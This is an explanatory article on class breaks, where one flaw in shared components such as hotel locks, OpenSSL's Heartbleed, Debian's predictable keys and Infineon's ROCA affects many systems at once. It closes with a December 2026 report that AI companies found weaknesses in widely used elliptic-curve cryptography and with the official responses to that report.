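# Class breaks: how one flaw in shared software or a shared AI model reaches every system that depends on it

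## What a class break is and how shared software makes one possible

In computer security, a class break is a weakness that leaves every system of a certain kind open to the same attack, because they all contain the same flawed part. That part might be an operating system, a piece of code used in thousands of programs, a chip that generates secret keys or, more recently, an AI model on which many companies build their products. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, did the most to popularize the term. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) defines it as a vulnerability that "breaks not just one system, but an entire class of systems". Its examples include an operating-system flaw that lets an attacker take over every computer running that system, and a flaw in webcams and video recorders that lets an attacker recruit them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

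The term was at least ten years old by then. Schneier (2006), in *My Data, Your Machine*, used it for devices that hold one party's secrets but are in another party's possession, such as cards that store money, or players for copy-protected films. The device's owner can take it apart at leisure. Only one owner has to succeed, because that person can then write software that opens every other device of the same class. Schneier concluded that the protection must withstand the smartest and best-funded attacker, whereas an ordinary safe only has to withstand the burglars who actually try to open it.

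People who worked on copy protection called this "break once run everywhere". One remedy is to give each machine its own secret key, so that breaking into one machine reveals nothing about the next. Wagner (2002), in *Cryptogram*, replied to a defender of this remedy that its value depends on the application, because unique keys in the hardware do not help if the program running on top is itself open to such an attack. A 2006 case supports his point. Schneier (2006), in *Class Break of TiVoToGo DRM*, announced that the copy protection on recordings from TiVo video recorders had been broken, and a day later added the correction that programmers had rebuilt the decryption software but nobody could open a recording without that customer's own key. Some readers thought the first version was right, because the protection existed to stop customers from making free copies, and one customer with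 a valid key could now strip the protection from a recording and pass it to everybody. Whether something counts as a class break therefore depends on what the system was supposed to prevent.

### Locks, burglaries and floods

Schneier's best-known illustration of a class break compares mechanical door locks with electronic ones. An attacker must pick each mechanical lock separately, which takes skill and time, and success with one does not guarantee success with another of the same design. In the electronic locks that hotels use, an attacker may find a design flaw that lets them make a key card for every door. If the attacker publishes software that exploits the flaw, people with no skill can open the doors too. If the locks are on the internet, someone in another country could open them all at once.

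A shared weakness alone does not make a class break possible. As one reader commented under Schneier's *Class Breaks*, liquid nitrogen and a hammer will break any padlock, but someone still has to walk up to each one. With software, an attacker can exploit the same flaw on many systems without going to each of them. Finding the flaw used to take a clever person, but that is becoming less necessary. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published in April 2026, Schneier wrote that AI systems had become dramatically better at finding and exploiting flaws automatically within a few months. He expected open-source code to draw the most attacks, including the open-source parts of commercial products, because flaws are easier to find when the source code is public.

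Hotel locks have since provided a real case, though a less clear-cut one than the illustration. Schneier (2024), in *Security Vulnerability in Saflok’s RFID-Based Keycard Locks*, described work by Ian Carroll, Lennert Wouters and other researchers on Saflok locks, which are used on 3 million doors in 13,000 properties. The attacker obtains any card from the target hotel, reads a code from it with a $300 device, and writes two new cards. The first card rewrites some of the lock's data and the second opens the door. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-29916* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, attributes the flaw partly to the system computing its keys from only an identification number. It also specifies that the attacker needs a card from that particular property, although an expired one will do. The same method therefore works at every affected hotel, but someone has to carry it out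 in person at each one.

Each lock also had to be repaired individually. The maker, Dormakaba, started telling hotels about the problem in early 2023, but by March 2024 hotels had updated only 36 percent of the locks. Schneier guessed that many would never be safe. An earlier flaw in Onity locks was harder to repair. According to Security Magazine, new software could not fix those locks, and every affected one needed a new circuit board. Thieves acted before the locks were repaired. The ACLU, in *Hotel Lock Security Vulnerability is Reminder of Government’s Ambiguous Role in Protecting Security*, mentions a string of high-tech thefts at Houston hotels in the summer of 2012.

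Schneier's other comparison comes from insurance. Burglaries and house fires strike different houses in a neighbourhood over the year, whereas a flood or an earthquake strikes every house or none. In a town of 10,000 houses, each with a 1 percent risk of loss per year, an insurer can expect an average of 100 claims a year under either pattern. If the losses are independent burglaries, the number will rarely fall outside the range from 80 to 120. If the risk is a flood that takes every house or none, on average one year in a hundred brings 10,000 claims and the others bring none. Insurers can cover both, but they need much larger reserves for the flood. Schneier claims that computers are moving one area of life after another from the burglary pattern to the flood pattern.

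As Schneier himself points out, the comparison has a limit. Unlike floods, attackers look for a flaw that gives them access to every system that has it, and they use it until someone repairs it. The insurer's 1 percent therefore has no equivalent here. The chance that someone finds a flaw depends on how many people are searching and how hard, and attackers have more reason to search for a flaw in ten million machines than for a flaw in only ten. Defenders also search harder where more is at stake, which is one reason researchers still dispute whether a monoculture, a population of systems that mostly run the same component, is more dangerous on balance.

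### What programs share, and why

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an *exploit* as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. A *patch* is what NIST calls a "repair job" for a piece of programming. The maker publishes the patch, but it doesn't protect a machine until the owner installs it, and much of the harm from class breaks happens between publication and installation.

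Most programs call libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for common jobs such as reading image files or compressing data. A library that a program needs is called a dependency. Libraries have dependencies of their own, so a program usually also contains these transitive dependencies, which its authors never chose and may not know about.

Cryptographic libraries handle encryption, digital signatures and key generation. Much of this work uses pairs of keys, each made up of a public key that the owner hands out freely and a private key that the owner keeps secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The private key also produces signatures that anyone can check with the public key. When a browser connects to a bank and receives a public key, it needs a certificate to tell whose key it is. NIST describes a certificate as a digital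 document that binds a name to a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority (CA). NIST's *Certificate Authority (CA)* defines a CA as the trusted body that issues and revokes certificates. Browsers come with a list of CAs they accept. A thief who copies the bank's private key can use the bank's certificate to pose as the bank until the certificate expires or browsers start rejecting it.

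Almost everyone uses the same few cryptographic libraries, mainly because mistakes in cryptographic code are hard to notice. The code can give the right answer every time and still leak the key. On modern processors, for example, the operations inside RSA, a widely used public-key algorithm, take slightly different amounts of time, and an attacker who measures the differences can work out the private key. Ordinary testing would never catch this. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a paper on smart cards, Schneier and Shostack (1999) named implementation failures as a primary cause of cryptographic failure in the field and held that the best safeguard is to let many people examine a system in public. They were not writing about libraries, but the advice applies to them too. Few companies can attract that kind of examination for their own code, so they use code that has already had some. Any mistake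 the examiners missed is then in their product and in every other product that uses the code.

### Where the shared flaw sits

How hard it is to repair a class break depends more on what the systems have in common than on how clever the attack is.

The shallowest shared flaws are in configuration. If a manufacturer ships every camera with the same password, the cameras can be vulnerable even if their code has no mistakes. Changing the password takes a minute per camera, but owners have to know about the problem and remember that they have the camera.

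An implementation flaw is a mistake in a program that carries out a sound algorithm. Early reports often mistake such a flaw for one in the underlying design. Schneier described in his newsletter a timing leak in certain implementations of SSL, the protocol that protected web connections at the time, which the first news stories treated as a flaw in the protocol. A protocol flaw would have required changes to every website and browser, whereas a flaw in one implementation requires only the users of that code to replace it. They may have several copies to replace, since programs often carry a library inside them instead of using the one installed on the machine. If the flaw could leak private keys, as Heartbleed in the OpenSSL library could, the owners must also replace the keys and certificates.

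Keys can also be weak from the moment they are generated. As Schneier put it elsewhere, the algorithm may be secure while the method of producing keys leaves fewer possible keys than there should be, so an attacker can search through them. The Parallax's *Trying to secure the 21st century ID card (Q&A)* (2017) describes one such case, a flaw known as ROCA that caused Infineon chips to generate weakened RSA keys for identity cards and access fobs around the world, including 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Repairing the generator does not fix the keys it has already made, so every affected card needs a new key and a new certificate.

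When the flaw is in an algorithm or a standard, every correct implementation has it, so careful programming does not help. If ten teams independently wrote their own libraries, all ten libraries would be vulnerable to the same attack. Fixing the flaw requires a different algorithm, and both ends of every connection must support it before either can stop using the old one.

A class break can combine flaws at more than one level. The Saflok attack used weaknesses both in Dormakaba's own encryption and in MIFARE Classic, a card technology that many lock makers buy. On their question-and-answer page, to which Zeus News links, the researchers advise against MIFARE Classic for any security-sensitive use, but add that other manufacturers' locks using such cards are not open to this attack. The class was therefore limited to locks that used Dormakaba's part of the design.

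Last, many customers may rely on one hosted service, which is software that runs on the provider's machines and that customers reach over the internet. The provider fixes the flaw once for everyone, often within hours, though customers may still have to change any passwords or keys the service held for them. Until the provider acts, they can do little except disconnect.

### Outages and accidents

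An attack on a hosted service can look like a class break from the outside. Another reader of Schneier's essay pointed out that someone who took over a lock maker's cloud service could open every door the company had sold, but that this would not be a class break "by the strict definition". The attacker would have broken one system, which is a single point of failure, and would not need to repeat the attack. The householder's door is open in either case, but recovery is different. Once the operator removes the intruder from the service, the doors are safe again. A flaw copied into a million locks stays in each of them until someone repairs that lock, and an attacker can keep using it quietly against one victim at a time.

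Machines that share a component can also fail together without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines (TRT World, *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices*, 2024). Those machines were evidently important, since airlines grounded flights, broadcasters went off air, and patients and bank customers lost access to services.

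CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February the company had added a new kind of detection rule to its Falcon sensor, a program that runs partly inside the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. The rule's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every rule sent out left the 21st field as a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never checked it. The July update contained a rule that specified the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking software passed the rule because it was written as if the sensor supplied 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. The code had no check to prevent this, and the company had not released the update in stages, which would have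 shown the fault on a small group of machines first. About 99 percent of the sensors were online again by 29 July.

Much of this resembles a class break: every copy contained the same mistake, which lay dormant for months, and a channel reached all the copies. But an outsider had no way to trigger the mistake on purpose. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company's own analysis and a third-party review both found that an attacker could not exploit the bug. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these updates and given customers more control over when they receive them. These changes are clearly the right remedy for accidents, but staging also delays the rules that detect new attacks, most of all for machines in the last stage.

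## Three flaws in cryptographic libraries and how each one worked

Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library from 2012 to 2014, let anyone on the internet make a program read past the end of some data and send back what it found. The attacker could also choose how far the program read. The CrowdStrike sensor crashed because of a similar error, reading past the end of a list, but no outsider could trigger it.

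Heartbleed, the weak keys of Debian Linux and the ROCA flaw in Infineon's chips are among the best-documented class breaks in cryptography. They show how one mistake reaches many systems, but not how often that happens, because researchers mostly study flaws that have caused alarm. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues counted 14 serious flaws that OpenSSL had documented over 13 years. Six let attackers run their own code and eight leaked information. Twelve were mistakes in the code and two were weaknesses in the protocol, so coding mistakes like Heartbleed were the usual kind among the library's known serious flaws.

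### Heartbleed

In *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension*, Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2012) gave each side of a TLS connection a way to check that the other side was still there. They intended it mainly for DTLS, a variant of TLS that runs over channels that do not guarantee delivery. The only other way to check a DTLS connection was to renegotiate it, which is slow. OpenSSL also answered heartbeats on ordinary web connections, which hardly need them.

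A heartbeat request starts with one byte for the message type and two bytes that state the payload's length. The payload, which can be anything, comes next, followed by at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver must send back an exact copy of the payload. If the stated length is too large, the standard requires the receiver to discard the message without answering, but OpenSSL's programmers left that step out.

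Suppose a client sends a payload of one byte, the letter A, and states its length correctly. The request is 1 + 2 + 1 + 16 = 20 bytes long, and the server returns the A. Now the client sends the same 20 bytes but writes 16,384 in the length field. A correct server calculates that the message should be 1 + 2 + 16,384 + 16 = 16,403 bytes long and drops it because only 20 arrived. A vulnerable server skips this check and copies 16,384 bytes from its memory into the reply, starting at the A. The first byte is the A, the next 16 are the request's own padding, and the other 16,367 are whatever the server had stored after the message.

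Those bytes could contain passwords, other users' data or the server's private key. The attacker could not choose which bytes came back, but could repeat the request. Each request could extract at most about 64 KB, because a two-byte length field cannot hold a number above 65,535. A malicious server could also use the attack to read the memory of a client that used OpenSSL.

The repair was small. According to NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, the code did not check whether the message was long enough to hold its fixed parts or whether the claimed payload fitted inside it. OpenSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* credits Neel Mehta of Google with finding the flaw, and Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller with preparing the fix.

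OpenSSL's developers added the heartbeat code on 31 December 2011 and released it on 14 March 2012 in version 1.0.1, the first version to support TLS 1.1 and 1.2. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) points out that the vulnerable versions had spread widely because security professionals had been urging developers to adopt those newer protocols. Operators could not switch heartbeats off in a configuration file and had to recompile the library instead. The flaw affected only users of certain OpenSSL versions, because older releases lacked the heartbeat code and other TLS libraries, such as GnuTLS and NSS, either discarded the false request or did not support heartbeats.

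The flaw went unreported for two years, and then two groups found it within two weeks of each other. Durumeric and colleagues reconstructed the sequence. Mehta found it on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day but did not tell OpenSSL's core team until 1 April. The security firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April and reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity centre. When OpenSSL's team learned that a second group had found the flaw, they decided to publish the repair, which they did on 7 April. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook knew in advance, and several Linux distributions got less than a day's notice. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper got none, although many organisations depended on them for the repaired code.

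The flaw was discovered twice in a short time, so somebody may have found it even earlier and kept quiet. Durumeric and colleagues searched network traffic that four sites had recorded and found no attacks from before the announcement. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker with such a valuable secret would probably have used it sparingly, and perhaps not against those sites.

### Debian's predictable keys

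A program that generates a key needs numbers that nobody else can predict, and it cannot get them by calculation alone. OpenSSL therefore collects unpredictable data from the operating system in a pool, mixes it with a hash function (which scrambles any input into a short, random-looking output) and draws its random numbers from the result. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, and one fair coin flip has one bit. An attacker who knows how the program works never has to search more possibilities than the pool could have produced, however long the key is.

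Debian is a version of Linux whose maintainers adapt thousands of programs to work together, and other versions, including Ubuntu, build on it. In 2006 the maintainer of its OpenSSL package was trying to remove warnings from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) traces the warnings to two identical lines of code, each of which mixed the contents of a block of memory into the pool OpenSSL uses to generate random numbers. One line was in the function that delivers random numbers, where the block was memory set aside for the output and not yet filled. OpenSSL's programmers had mixed in whatever old data was there because they thought it might help and would do no harm. Valgrind warns about this because a program that reads memory it has never filled usually has a bug.

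The other line was in the function that adds fresh randomness to the pool. There the block held the data from the operating system, and the function's only purpose was to mix that data in.

On 1 May 2006 the maintainer asked OpenSSL's mailing list about removing both lines, admitting to having no idea what effect this would have. Someone with an OpenSSL address answered: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Another person reported no trouble with an existing option that silenced the warnings, but that option removed only the harmless line. After the maintainer removed both, the pool received none of the randomness meant for it. OpenSSL is designed to refuse to produce random numbers when it estimates that the pool contains too little entropy. This safeguard failed because the damaged function still raised the estimate each time it ran.

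Cox blames the process more than the people, since the maintainer knew the limits of their understanding and asked the experts. One of Cox's readers objected that permission to remove code "if it helps with debugging" isn't permission to remove it from the version everybody uses, and Cox conceded that the exchange could be read that way. He thought an OpenSSL developer who saw the old and new versions side by side would probably have caught the mistake. Debian might have prompted such a review by sending the change back to OpenSSL, but it did not. Everyone who ran the original code was safe, so the case is fair evidence for preferring one well-examined common version to many local ones.

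OpenSSL still mixed in the process number, which Linux assigns to each running program and which at the time went up to 32,767. The output also depended on the type of processor, of which Debian distinguished three, so there were 3 × 32,767 = 98,301 possible streams of random numbers. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) gives a larger figure of 294,912 keys for each key size, which equals 9 × 32,768. Even that is only about 18 bits of entropy, whereas a secure key needs more than a hundred. A computer that generates one key per second would produce the smaller set in 27 hours and the larger in three and a half days. Security researchers soon published lists of the keys, which let an attacker look up a public key and find the matching private key.

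Testing did not reveal the flaw, and Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have, because the numbers from any single run looked random and the repetition was visible only to someone who compared keys from different runs. He also thought the process number had helped hide the mistake, because without it every machine of the same type would have made the same key and somebody would have noticed much sooner.

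*I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is an account by a system administrator at a marketing company in Reno, Nevada. A few months after Debian released the flawed package in its stable version in April 2007, the administrator noticed that over half of the company's new virtual servers had the same SSH host key. (SSH is a program for logging in to remote machines, and the host key proves a machine's identity.) The company set up every server with the same script on the same minimal system, so the key generator got the same process number nearly every time. When the administrator tried to reproduce the problem, the extra commands changed the process number and the duplicates went away. The administrator gave the servers new keys and moved on to other work.

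Luciano Bello found the flaw by accident, when he was generating many prime numbers for a project and got some of them more than once. *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) announced the flaw on 13 May 2008, after it had been in Debian for 20 months.

Weimer advised users to recreate every key that the flawed package had generated. For DSA, a signature algorithm, even that was not enough. Each DSA signature uses a new secret number k, and part of the signature is

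s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod q

where x is the private key, h is a hash of the message, and r and q are public. Anyone who can guess k can solve this equation for x. A DSA key from a perfectly good machine was therefore no longer safe if its owner had used it even once on an affected Debian system. Programs that relied on a different library escaped. According to Debian, MIT's version of the login system Kerberos seemed to be fine because it had its own cryptographic code, while users of Heimdal, another version, had to change their keys because Heimdal called OpenSSL.

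Debian published separate instructions for replacing the keys of some thirty programs, and shipped a blacklist of weak keys so that SSH servers could reject them. The early blacklists covered only the default key lengths, and users found that a list made with SSH's key generator missed equally weak keys from OpenSSL's own command-line tool. When a server's key was replaced, each user's SSH program warned of a possible attack at the next login, and the user had to override a warning that is normally worth heeding. Machines that had never run Debian could also be at risk, because people copy their public keys to every server they log in to. Weak Debian keys were still in use on SSH servers in 2013, according to Heninger's slides.

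### ROCA

The flaw was in how Infineon's library used the random numbers its chips generated. The chips' source of random numbers had no known fault. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues found the flaw without seeing any of the library's code.

To make an RSA key, a program chooses two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product N. Anyone who can split N back into p and q has the private key. The usual way to find a prime is to take a random number, test whether it is prime and try again if it isn't, which is slow on the small processor of an identity card. Infineon's library built its primes from a formula instead, most likely to save time:

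p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here M is the product of at least the first few dozen primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a vary from one prime to the next. A number of this form can't be divisible by any of the small primes in M, so fewer candidates fail the test.

A small example shows the drawback. Let M be 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Primes above 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12 of these, including 17, 79 and 83, so the formula never produces primes that leave the other 36. It can produce 227, which leaves a remainder of 17, and 499, which leaves 79. Their product, 113,273, leaves 83, which is also among the 12, because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537. Someone who sees only the product can therefore check it for signs of the formula, though with so small an M, one in four ordinary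 products would show the same signs by chance.

For 512-bit keys, the real M is the product of the first 39 primes and is 219 bits long. Each prime in the key has 256 bits, which leaves 256 − 219 = 37 bits for k. The exponent a adds another 62 bits, so each prime has 99 bits of entropy, whereas a freely chosen 256-bit number would have 256.

The check is also almost never wrong at this size, since an ordinary 512-bit N would pass it with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵⁴. Testing whether a number is a power of 65537 modulo M is usually very hard, but it takes microseconds when M is a product of small primes, so anyone with a collection of public keys could pick out the vulnerable ones on a laptop. Nemec and colleagues tried the test on 3 million keys from Infineon's library and a million from OpenSSL, and it classified every one correctly.

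Because 99 bits is still far too many to search, the researchers used a method by the cryptographer Don Coppersmith that can complete a prime once half of its bits are known. A correct guess of a gives the remainder of p after division by M, which is more information than the method needs, but a 2048-bit key has about 2²⁵⁵ values of a, far too many to try. Since the method could work with less information, the researchers replaced M with a smaller number made from only some of its prime factors, for which the formula still holds and 65537 has far fewer distinct powers. For a 2048-bit key, this left about 21 billion guesses at 0.2 seconds each. The table gives their worst-case estimates, and on average an attacker would need half as much.

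| RSA key length | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.84 × 10²⁵ years | out of reach |
| 4096 bits | 1.28 × 10⁹ years | out of reach |

An attacker can divide the guesses among thousands of machines, so 141 years of computing can be done in far less time. Keys of 3072 bits are harder to break than the longest keys because the library used the same M for them as for 2048-bit keys, which leaves the attacker much less surplus information to give up. Nemec and colleagues factored randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1024 bits. For 2048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys on an affected card, picked the 24 that their method would reach soonest, and broke each within a week. The figure for an average 2048-bit key is therefore an extrapolation, but a safe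 one, because the number of guesses is known and each takes about the same time.

The flawed library had been in use since at least 2012. The researchers became suspicious when they examined large numbers of keys and saw that those from Infineon's chips left an uneven pattern of remainders. They told Infineon in early February 2017 and the public in mid-October. Products containing the library had passed two demanding certification schemes, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria. Even for certification, Infineon had supplied the library only in compiled form, without the source code. Nemec and colleagues also noticed that the formula resembled a published method for generating keys on smart cards. The published method chooses a new random value where Infineon's library always used 65537, and it does not have this weakness. Outside cryptographers with access to the source code might well have spotted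 the difference.

The flaw posed a greater risk to Estonia than to most countries because Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public and private services and to sign legally binding documents. Someone who computed a card's private key could do both in the owner's name without having the card. Estonia also ran a public directory of its citizens' public keys. Nemec and colleagues sampled the keys of 130,152 citizens from it and found that 55 percent were vulnerable. All the keys they sampled from e-residents, foreigners who hold an Estonian digital identity, were vulnerable too.

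The researchers informed the authorities on 30 August 2017. They also wrote that Infineon had notified affected parties, but *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (Estonian Information System Authority, 2018) reported that Estonia never received the warning it expected from its vendors. *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (The Register, 2017) reported that one of the government's first steps was to close the directory, which made the keys harder to collect but did not strengthen them.

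Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains why the obvious remedies were unavailable. Replacing the cards would have taken at least a year. Sound RSA keys could not be generated on another computer and loaded onto the card, because legally binding signatures require a key that was generated on the card and has never left it. The chip could not generate 3072-bit RSA keys either. Estonia instead switched the cards to elliptic curves, a different kind of public-key cryptography that the flaw did not affect and that the chip already had code for. Most signing software was ready because the country's mobile-phone identity system had made the same change some years earlier, but card drivers and many websites still needed work.

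The cards could also receive updates over the internet, although the system was not designed to handle so many at once. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), the authority released the update on 25 October, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards from 3 November, and owners had updated about 330,000 of them by early December. Suspension was less disruptive than the revocation that other countries chose, because owners could renew their certificates from home. *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards* (2017) reports that when the suspension was announced, the prime minister said there had been no known identity theft.

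The same library was in many trusted platform modules, chips on a computer's circuit board that store keys and help check that the machine has started up unaltered. Nemec and colleagues found vulnerable modules in 10 of the 41 laptops they examined. Breaking a module's main storage key could let a thief decrypt the disk of a stolen laptop that relied on the module and a PIN, although the researchers did not try this. Another key in each module is permanent, so the owner can't replace it even after learning that it is weak. Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected tens of millions of devices or more in total, while the Estonian Information System Authority put the number at a billion chips or more.

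### What it took to repair each flaw

Attackers exploited Heartbleed by sending requests to a running server, so installing the patch stopped the leak. But any private key an attacker had already copied still worked, and operators could not tell a copied key from one that had stayed secret. They therefore had to replace their keys and revoke the old certificates. Durumeric and colleagues found that some operators got a new certificate but kept the old private key, which made the replacement useless. *On Heartbleed*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, suggests that administrators are used to patching but not to handling certificates. It adds that some may have thought a quick patch had kept the exposure short, when the flaw had been exploitable for two years.

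An attacker exploiting the Debian or ROCA flaw needs only the public key to work out the private key offline, so patching a server doesn't protect a weak key already in use. Unlike the victim of a Heartbleed theft, the owner of a weak key can detect the problem. CRoCS's *Vulnerable RSA generation CVE-2017-15361*, the discoverers' public notice of ROCA, came with tools that let anyone test a key. Attackers can run the same tests, so publishing them starts a race between owners replacing weak keys and attackers looking for them.

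Debian users could generate good keys on the same machine after updating it, but the owner of an affected smart card usually can't, because the library is in read-only memory and keeps producing weak RSA keys for as long as the card exists. Nemec and colleagues expected shops to keep selling such cards for several years. If the card and the rules allow it, owners can import a key made elsewhere, choose a key length that the attack does not reach, or use another algorithm. Computer makers issued updates for some affected products. Estonia's update bypassed the flawed RSA code, which was possible only because the chip contained an alternative.

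The three flaws also differ in how much effort an attacker needs for each further victim, which affects how far a class break spreads in practice. A Heartbleed attacker had to send a few requests to each server and needed some luck to get anything useful back. An attacker who has computed the list of Debian keys once can use it against every weak machine in the world. With ROCA, the attacker can reuse the method but must repeat the computation for each key. At the researchers' prices for rented computing, breaking an average 2048-bit key would have cost 20,000 dollars, and breaking one on each of Estonia's 760,000 suspended cards would have cost about 15 billion dollars. An attacker would probably not have spent 20,000 dollars on most citizens' keys, but might have done so for a minister or the head of a bank.

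## When the weakness is in the mathematics

Heartbleed did not affect websites that used GnuTLS, because GnuTLS had its own code. A weakness in an algorithm that both GnuTLS and OpenSSL offered would have affected those websites too. Installing another library doesn't fix such a weakness, so the owner has to change to another algorithm, as Estonia did after ROCA.

In December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses of this kind in cryptography that protects the internet. They have not said which algorithms are affected. Most of the outside evidence suggests the weaknesses are in elliptic-curve cryptography, the family of algorithms Estonia switched to, though not necessarily in the curve its cards use.

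Programmers have few public-key algorithms to choose from. Each one needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without knowing a secret. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in July 2026 that researchers have found only a handful of suitable mathematical problems, and that too few people have studied even the oldest of them to rule out better attacks. He worries less about ciphers such as AES, which encrypt the traffic once both sides share a key, because their designers can make them as messy as they like.

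### Elliptic curves and P-256

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. A rule for "adding" any two points in the set always gives another point in the set. Everyone starts from the same published point G. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point dG, the sum of d copies of G.

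On the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with G = (5, 1), someone whose private key is 13 publishes 13G, which is (16, 4). The owner computes it quickly by doubling G to get 2G, 4G and 8G, then adding 8G + 4G + G. An attacker who sees only (16, 4) has to find out which multiple of G it is, which is easy here because there are only 18 possibilities. P-256, a curve that NIST standardized, uses a 256-bit prime and has about 2²⁵⁶ points. The owner still needs only a few hundred steps, but the best published attack needs about 2¹²⁸, far more than all the world's computers could manage.

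ECDSA, the usual signature algorithm for P-256, uses almost the same formula as the DSA signatures that Debian's weak keys exposed. Here the private key is d, and r comes from the x-coordinate of the point kG, where k is again a fresh secret number. A faster way to compute d from the public key dG would let an attacker sign anything in the owner's name, and no patch to a library could prevent it.

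Many organisations use elliptic curves because the US government recommended them. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steve Bellovin writes that RSA, published in 1978, was the only public-key algorithm available when the commercial internet began in 1994. Elliptic curves were more efficient and had shorter keys. In 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects secret US government systems, urged people to switch to them from RSA. Ten years later it advised those who had not yet switched not to spend money on doing so. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would break both RSA and elliptic curves, and the NSA wanted users to wait for algorithms that would resist it. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* calls such algorithms post-quantum. NIST ran an open competition and published the first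 standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its reason, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), was that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice.

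The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority keys that use ECDSA with P-256. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, announced that it would also move away from P-256 but set no date.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, also confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and added that it concerned algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

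In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They moved up the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, which suggests they don't regard the problem as remote.

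The companies also said that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's 30 November papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. Many people had confused the two. According to Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), the improvement in those papers appears only on problems much larger than the ones ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

### Which algorithm is affected

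Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, tried to work out the answer from the NSA's technical advice. The agency had told operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems, including all elliptic curves except the larger P-384 and P-521. It still accepted certificates based on P-384 and 3072-bit RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256 and Curve25519, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would pose no threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the agency mentioned no such advance.

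Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3072 bits. The same list would probably have appeared even without a new attack. This is a good reason not to read so much into the list, but Hurst wrote the day before Google singled out P-256, and Google's decision is easier to explain if Valsorda is right.

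This would be stronger evidence if Google had explained its reasons, but it referred only to "increased urgency". According to *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), Mozilla's cryptographers wrote that nobody had told them what the discoveries were. They were assuming a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, which might pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets from well-equipped states. The browser makers may therefore be reacting to the same hints as everyone else.

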